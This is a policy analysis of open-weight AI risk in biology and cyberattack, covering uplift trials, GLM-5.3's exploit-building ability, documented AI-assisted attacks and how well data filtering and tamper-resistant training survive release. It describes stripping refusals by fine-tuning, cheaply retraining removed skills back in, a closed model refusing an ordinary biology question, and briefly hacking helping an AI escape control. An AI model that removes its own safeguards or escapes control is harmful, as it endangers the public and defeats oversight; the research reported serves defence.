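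The OpenAI team therefore acted as the attacker. They assumed the attacker would be a technically skilled group with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, able to train an existing model further but not to build one like it from scratch. They produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused a request and was as capable as before. Then they gave it access to the web and trained it to be as good as possible at biology, and did a similar exercise for hacking.

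OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Its closed model o3 was below that level, which made it a useful comparison. The team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker might get by tricking the public version. They also compared gpt-oss with leading open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The table gives the results in biology.

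| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four outside tests | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

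SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran the outside tests with OpenAI. The modified model fell well short of human experts at debugging protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so the study underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But the study also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that the public could not use. If o3's safeguards worked well, attackers could not get its full abilities, and a downloadable model nearly as good would have added more than the scores suggest.

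The result was also soon out of date. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as having High capability in biology when it published the study. Open-weight models were likely to reach that level too if they stayed only a few months behind closed ones.

The open-weight models of 2026 have surpassed the scores in the gpt-oss study. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The study's finding that gpt-oss added little beyond the open-weight models of August 2025 therefore gives no reassurance about GLM-5.2 or its successors. The study's method is still useful, and any developer could repeat it.

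### What volunteers achieved with AI

A model's test scores don't show whether a person can understand its advice and carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the additional filters that companies use to catch dangerous biology requests.

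The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone and received only a description of the goal, with no protocol. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, though this gap could plausibly be due to chance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

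So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not prove that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. It gives better evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase for beginners using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

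AI helped far more with work that people could do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each used either AI or only the internet throughout. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87).

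On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with AI did better than experts who used only the internet. The models often did better still alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small, and participants knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected their effort. But these problems can't easily explain such a large difference.

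Anthropic also ran trials of this kind on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Zhang and colleagues report that the models notably improved novices' work on how to acquire biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials often had only eight to ten participants, so a couple of unusually able people could change the result.

All of these experiments used closed models. The laboratory trial is still a fair guide to open-weight models of similar ability, because its participants didn't face the usual filters. But Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, which is less suited to a decision about release because a would-be attacker can already use closed models and older open ones. For a model no stronger than those in the trial, the measured uplift is therefore closer to an upper limit on what one more release would add. OpenAI's gpt-oss study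 used a more suitable baseline but had no human participants.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The newest evaluations of open-weight models measure what the models will answer more than what people can do with the answers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also left the model's trained refusals in place, so the results show only how much people can get by asking.

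On a test of olympiad-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent, compared with 79 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 83 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The test covers physics and chemistry as well as biology and is unrelated to weapons, but the scores suggest that GLM-5.2 is not far behind in the scientific reasoning an attacker would want.

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, tested GLM-5.2 on biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A more capable closed model may be less useful to an attacker than an open one if it reliably refuses to help.

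Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in September 2026 in which a researcher and a molecular biologist asked several models about a laboratory method for preparing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered, DeepSeek for five cents. The biologist scored each of their answers at 85 percent and Claude Opus 5's at 75 percent.

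One question graded by one expert isn't enough to rank the models, but the example complicates the argument about marginal risk. If closed models refuse ordinary biologists' questions, releasing an open model helps scientists more than a comparison of test scores would suggest. It may also help attackers more for the same reason, and both effects would grow as closed models become stricter.

None of these tests put people in a laboratory with an open-weight model, and all of them predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest such model. Developers and governments therefore have recent evidence about which questions open-weight models can answer and which they refuse, but they have to extrapolate the models' effect on laboratory work from closed models that are more than a year old.

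### Whether hands-on skill is still the obstacle

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Many sceptics think the main obstacles to making biological weapons are tacit knowledge, materials and organisation, so a model that gives perfect written advice removes only a lesser one. Others think models can increasingly replace the experienced colleague who used to pass on such skills.

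The laboratory trial partly supports each side. Only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, despite eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes. Hong and colleagues conclude that test scores may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory.

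Yet more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without AI or a teacher, though the researchers had expected this to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Some failures in a harder task came more from the models' mistakes than from a lack of manual skill. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't always recognise the mistakes. Better models may fix such errors.

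There is some evidence that AI can make up for a lack of experience in biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, on three biology tasks that normally require experience. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three, although the agents did worse when a task required new reasoning instead of published knowledge. In three follow-up experiments, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. For some tasks, though not all, robots let people buy equipment instead of acquiring tacit knowledge.

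*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that AI may provide much more uplift in digital analysis than in physical laboratory work. It also reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. The user still has to follow that guidance successfully, but its accuracy weakens the argument that models leave out what a practitioner would need to know.

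Both sides cite the historical case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. In 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people by releasing sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo underground. Before that, the group had spent years trying to make biological weapons. It had plenty of money, its own premises and members with scientific training, but as far as investigators could tell, its biological attacks killed nobody.

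To sceptics, this shows how little money and textbook knowledge achieve. If a wealthy group with trained scientists failed, a lone person with a chatbot should do worse. They can add Alexander's observation that most other biological terrorists have been incompetent too. Those who worry about AI reply that Aum already had much of what a model can't supply, including money, people and a willingness to kill, but may have lacked an expert to point out its mistakes. Because its work was secret, Aum could not easily consult outside specialists, whereas a group running an open-weight model on its own machines could ask anything without a company seeing the questions.

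The case can't show which explanation is right, because either poor advice or poor practical work would have led to failure. But it does show that lone novices are not the only attackers worth considering. The volunteers in the laboratory trial were beginners who worked by themselves, while Aum had a team that included trained scientists. Such a team might use AI better than the volunteers, since its members could ask sharper questions and notice bad answers. But it might also gain less, because it would already know much of what it could learn from the model. Trials with small teams of trained biologists would help settle this, though they would have to use harmless tasks.

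Materials and organisation are harder to study. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a working laboratory and supplies, so the trial did not test whether people could obtain these secretly. An attacker also has to pay for the work, keep others from talking and turn a laboratory result into a weapon. A model might help plan each of these steps, but it can't supply controlled materials or make accomplices trustworthy.

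Sceptics argue that the remaining obstacles limit how much a model can add to the danger, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of producing a sound plan and, given the plan, a 1 percent chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success is 0.2 percent. A model that quadruples the chance of a sound plan raises the overall chance to 0.8 percent, and one that guaranteed a sound plan would raise it only to 1 percent.

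A low chance of success per attempt is less reassuring if many people try. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 0.2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent. If a model raises the chance per attempt to 0.8 percent, that figure rises to about 55 percent. Practical obstacles would still defeat nearly every attacker, but a disaster would now be more likely than not. So even researchers who agreed about tacit knowledge could reach very different estimates of the danger, depending on how many people they expected to try.

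## What open-weight models have changed in cyberattack and defence

Criminals and spies attack computers every day, so researchers can compare test results with real attacks, whereas biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to estimate the danger from exercises with harmless materials. In late August 2026 Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which builds some kinds of cyberattack about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. The months since then give some indication of what happens when anyone can download a model with this ability.

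### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its first public comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, came out in July 2026 and covered DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

Part of the comparison used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest usually require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

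AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish without help. One has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few ranges, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long task.

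Together the tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI cares about this lag because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before attackers can download a similarly capable model.

The open models were also cheaper. Using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in an attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, so the cost of running a private copy may differ.

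The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI did little to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

CAISI, the American counterpart, used different tests and also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6. The table shows the models' scores on two tests. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack a system). CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. The score for Kimi K3 comes from a later CAISI assessment.

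| Model | Access | Progress on ExploitBench | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI turned off the filters around the closed models to measure their full ability, so in practice the gap between what an attacker can get from closed and open-weight models is smaller than the table shows.

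### GLM-5.3 and the model Anthropic withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic expected other models to catch up eventually. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would make the same jump as Mythos.

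GLM-5.3 largely did so, less than five months after the announcement. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their tests on 29 September, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main scores. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 percent), a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a second test, which used flaws in open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so.

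Anthropic also had a researcher set GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer. Fasano and colleagues found that the model's safeguards were weak.

Anthropic had reasons to find GLM-5.3 alarming, because it competes with Zhipu and had already decided that a model like this was too dangerous to publish. But CAISI, which sells nothing, had published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that CAISI placed the model about four months behind the American frontier. This fits Anthropic's comparison, because Mythos Preview was four months old when Zhipu announced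 GLM-5.3. The open model had nearly caught up with the best closed model of April, but closed models had improved since then.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026). It still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, 2026).

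When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, it found that the model had often memorised the original code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original can spot a planted change without much skill, so scores from such tests overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software. Closed models also memorise code, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Memorisation can't explain the browser attack, because nobody had known about those flaws.

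### Lambert's case that the fears were exaggerated

Nathan Lambert, who studies and builds open models, had argued from the start that an open-weight Mythos would be less dangerous than people feared. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects in April, he guessed that running a model of that size would take around 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than download it. He concluded that it would give the best attackers better tools without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

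The argument is right about teenagers but much less convincing for organised crime or governments, which can afford $10,000 a day. It also relied on the assumption that matching Mythos would take a model as large as Mythos. Lambert called his figures rough, and prices since then have been lower. At the rate Hyperstack quoted, renting enough chips for Kimi K3 costs about $1,500 a day. AISI's $46 runs suggest that an attacker can spend even less by paying a hosting company for each request, though the company can then see the requests and close the account.

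Lambert also valued the delay before open models reproduce what closed laboratories can do, which he estimated at 6 to 18 months. For this skill the delay was shorter, at least when counted from the day Anthropic announced Mythos. He conceded that hacking might be the point at which releasing a model becomes "morally grey", and said he didn't know how bad the state of the world's software was.

On 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that the model had reached the threshold that people feared and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks, but the result would have been "an acceleration" and not a sudden jump in risk. He accused critics of open models of making a prediction that was about to be proved wrong.

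Some people had predicted something close to that. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic had written only that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread, and gave no date. A quiet September is evidence against the prediction of immediate collapse, but much weaker evidence against Anthropic's vaguer warning. Criminals also need time to build a new tool into their operations, and victims may take months to notice a break-in.

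By the time Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, people were calling the month "Black October" because researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert still mostly stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. Many of the disclosures were good news in one respect, because someone was finding flaws and writing fixes.

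He also continued to argue that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build an exploit against users of the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website and then make money from what was stolen.

However, models also help with those other parts. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back the criminal economy, but that AI agents running privately could help with many tasks at once. On this view, a model can be a serious danger without matching Mythos at building exploits, and GLM-5.2 was already good enough to worry about. Anthropic's investigators likewise think that the risk from AI is greater across the whole course of an attack than in exploits alone. If they are right, ExploitBench scores don't fully measure the risk a release adds.

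### The attacks of 2026 and the models behind them

The best-documented attacks involved closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency. The group used AI to rework its tools whenever security products detected them, work that used to be slow and costly for attackers.

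In another set of cases, criminals stole data from companies and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. They used Claude partly with credentials stolen from its other customers, in one instance for about three weeks. One break-in at a software provider exposed the data of roughly 200 of the provider's customers. Anthropic found no hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

Private weights did not keep these attackers out, but they did let Anthropic notice the attackers, cut off their access and warn other people. Even so, three weeks is a long time for a stolen credential to remain in use.

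Blanco reports Lambert's observation that public information ties most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. This is partly because attacks using open models are harder to trace. Anthropic can read the records of how people misuse Claude on its service, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a criminal's own machines. Investigators may find the stolen files and the malicious code without learning which model wrote the code. Open models could therefore play a larger part than the documented cases suggest, though we can't tell how large from missing evidence.

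In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks mostly without human involvement. By August 2026 this method had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. In one case the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

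Besides the surge in disclosed flaws, Lambert describes an October uptick in reported hacks. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain.

A suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed at the end of the month. Lambert warns against reading much into cryptocurrency thefts, which were common long before capable models existed.

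By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco, and the rise later that month is also hard to attribute. The flood of disclosures came about two months after the model's release, which suggests a link. But attackers' software for directing AI agents had also spread by then, and attackers could try each newly disclosed flaw on organisations that had not yet installed the fix. Simply comparing the months before and after the release can't separate these causes.

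Lambert's early October claim that little had changed soon went out of date, but his forecast of an acceleration fits what he described at the end of the month. Reported hacks had increased by then, though he thought the chaos was still confined to companies that run large digital products. Open models may not have caused all of the increase, since some attackers would otherwise have used stolen access to a closed model. The developer can withdraw that access, but no company can cut off a downloaded model, so open models probably add most for attackers who expect to be caught and blocked.

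### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A release gives defenders the same abilities, so they can search their own software for flaws at low cost without showing it to an outside company. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that scans collections of code, alongside GLM-5.3. Zhipu and its partners found 2,436 flaws before publishing the weights, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old, and human reviewers had missed them for decades. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 defensively after its breach.

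Defenders can also get these benefits without an open release. Those in Anthropic's programme found their 10,000 flaws with a model that attackers could not download. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. The advantage of open weights is that they give access to the many organisations that no company would invite into such a programme.

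One reason to expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run is that a given version of a program contains a limited number of flaws. Once its developer has repaired one, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the repair. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If defenders repair 95 of them first, the attacker's chance of finding an unrepaired flaw drops to 41 percent, and if they repair 99, to 10 percent. A head start of a few months is therefore valuable to defenders, but it helps much less if they finish only part of the work.

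The short run is harder for defenders because repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it. The software's makers have to write and test a repair, and then every user has to install it. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that organisations had not yet repaired. Blanco reports that Anthropic spent $20.40 producing an exploit for one publicly known flaw with GLM-5.3.

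Suppose a hospital installs security patches two weeks after they are released. If attackers need a month to turn a patch into an exploit, the hospital is safe from that flaw. If a model lets them do it in a day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days each time. The hospital needs staff who can install patches quickly or equipment that updates itself, and a better model for finding flaws would not help it much.

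Open models help defenders most where an organisation writes its own software and can change it at once. They do less for a small water company that runs old equipment and has no security staff, and such organisations are also the least likely to use a model for defence. For the next year or two, the balance probably favours attackers against slow and poorly protected victims, and it may favour defenders in the software that gets the most attention. This is a judgement about the direction, since nobody has counted the attacks that open models prevented.

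Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos on their desk. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would put the effort into securing government and private systems instead. AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly encourages organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. Delaying the release of such models could still help, because it would give owners more time to secure their systems.

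### Whether hacking can cause a catastrophe

Nothing recorded in the autumn amounts to catastrophic misuse in the sense of mass death or damage on a national scale. Even a theft of $10 billion would be less than 0.01 percent of the world's annual output. The devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis would mean losing more than half of that output for over a decade.

Much larger losses are possible because so many organisations depend on the same products. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Athey, Gandal and Moore, 2026) argues that this dependence has created many single points of failure, which attackers have strong reasons to target. Individual organisations are better protected than they used to be, but the paper concludes that growing exposure to shared failures has more than offset this. One successful attack on a common supplier can reach thousands of its customers, as some of Anthropic's cases showed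 on a smaller scale.

A model that finds flaws in widely used software is directly relevant to the danger of a catastrophic cyberattack. Attackers could plausibly cause national damage by disabling payments, power or communications for long enough, and people would die if hospitals and water supplies also failed. R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026) describes growing concern about such catastrophes after the Hugging Face breach and a series of allegedly Iranian-backed attacks on water utilities.

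It is much less clear how hacking could cause human extinction. Engineers can disconnect machines, restore backups and run some services by hand, and the damage doesn't spread from person to person as a disease does. Hacking might contribute indirectly to an existential catastrophe, for instance by setting off a war or helping an AI system escape control, but most of the danger would then come from the war or the AI system. Hacking therefore gives little direct support to the case for caution based on human survival, and a good deal more to the case based on national damage.

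Scott Alexander expected a warning to prompt a ban once the damage reached billions of dollars, and hacking may still provide that warning. The suspected theft from Binance was on that scale, but it would test his prediction only if investigators traced it to an open-weight model. The R Street Institute reports that some officials have joined technology companies and security experts in calling on the US government to act on the danger.

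A warning about hacking may not apply to other dangers. AISI cautions that its results are not evidence about models' other abilities, and a government could respond to every one of the autumn's attacks by improving its computer security and be no better prepared for an epidemic. How fast the ability spread is more widely relevant. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and by the end of August anyone could download a model nearly as good at building exploits. If a dangerous skill in biology spread as fast, defenders would have less than five months to prepare, while Amodei expects them to need years.

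## Whether safeguards can survive release

Much of the conflict over open weights would disappear if developers could publish a model without its most dangerous skills and nobody could put them back. Scientists and companies would keep most of the benefits of openness, while someone planning an attack would gain little from downloading the model. The refusals that developers train into today's open models do not achieve this, because users can remove them at low cost. Some models hardly refuse to begin with, and Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. Researchers are therefore trying to control what a model knows.

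Two main approaches aim to make safeguards survive release. Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns a dangerous skill. Tamper-resistant training tries to make the missing skill hard to add back when outsiders retrain the model. Only tamper-resistant training conflicts with the four freedoms of free software, because it limits users' power to change the model.

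### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest public test of filtering training data at the time. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and, for the others, removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. To keep the experiment safe, they tested the models on harmless knowledge that experts consider a good stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

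The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for technical terms from a list and cleared the more than 90 percent that contained too few. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then classified the rest. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the first had flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. The full process used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

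The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the target subjects, and no better than chance on the harder of two question formats. Filtering did not measurably lower their scores on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering also survived fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly weakened the other safeguards in the experiment. Ordinary users are therefore less likely to disable it by accident while adapting a model to their own work.

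Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one then did well. An attacker who has the right documents can therefore still get help with them from a filtered model.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the documents can also read them, so the model adds little. That is convincing when someone needs a single fact, but less so when a beginner has a hundred technical papers and may need help understanding them and noticing where they conflict.

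Circuit breaking, a form of tamper-resistant training, did better on this test. It trains a finished model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing, and it stopped the models from using the supplied passages. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model in the study resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied documents.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, expecting this to make the real facts harder to learn. It didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

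### What it costs to put a skill back

Withstanding 10,000 steps of training was a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Someone with the equipment and expertise to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more. O'Brien's team expected obtaining suitable training text to be the bigger obstacle. Even the harmless documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

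*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) estimated that the computing needed to reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had the text.

Their own experiment used protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

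Filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and its effect was greater in larger models. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations. With filtering, the same increase in size produced only 36 percent as much improvement on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. However, further training restored nearly all of the lost ability, even in the largest model, and the computing cost less than $80.

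The cost did rise with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to the number of weights, restoring a skill to a model as big as Kimi K3 would cost up to about $75,000. This estimate is rough because it extends the trend almost a thousandfold and applies it to a different kind of model. That sum would deter most lone amateurs, but not the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, whom the company assumed to have at least a million dollars' worth of computing.

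Combining the two approaches may raise an attacker's costs further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the training data and also, at intervals during training, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. To restore the knowledge in a model with a billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Even so, an attack could still be affordable, since 20 times an $80 cost is $1,600.

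The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes filtering as uniquely durable because nobody can reactivate a skill that a model never learned. But the protein results show that an attacker can teach the model the skill instead. Filtering is much more durable than the alternatives, but it is still easy to reverse when the data is available.

The protection therefore depends largely on how hard the data is to get. Most protein sequences are public, so Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding them. Text that explains how to make a weapon should be much harder to collect, although nobody has measured how much harder, or how good the text would have to be. Since one skilled group could publish a restored model for everyone else, the developer has to consider the resources of the best-equipped attacker.

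### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Companies had filtered training data before but had published little about what they removed or how well it worked. Moonshot provided an unusually clear comparison when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. For the public release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts and gave both versions an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The table shows the scores from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

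| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker could also make up some of the difference by allowing the model more than the three attempts it had at each task. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a fourth attempt would raise the released model's score from 81 to about 89 percent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the actual gain would be smaller.

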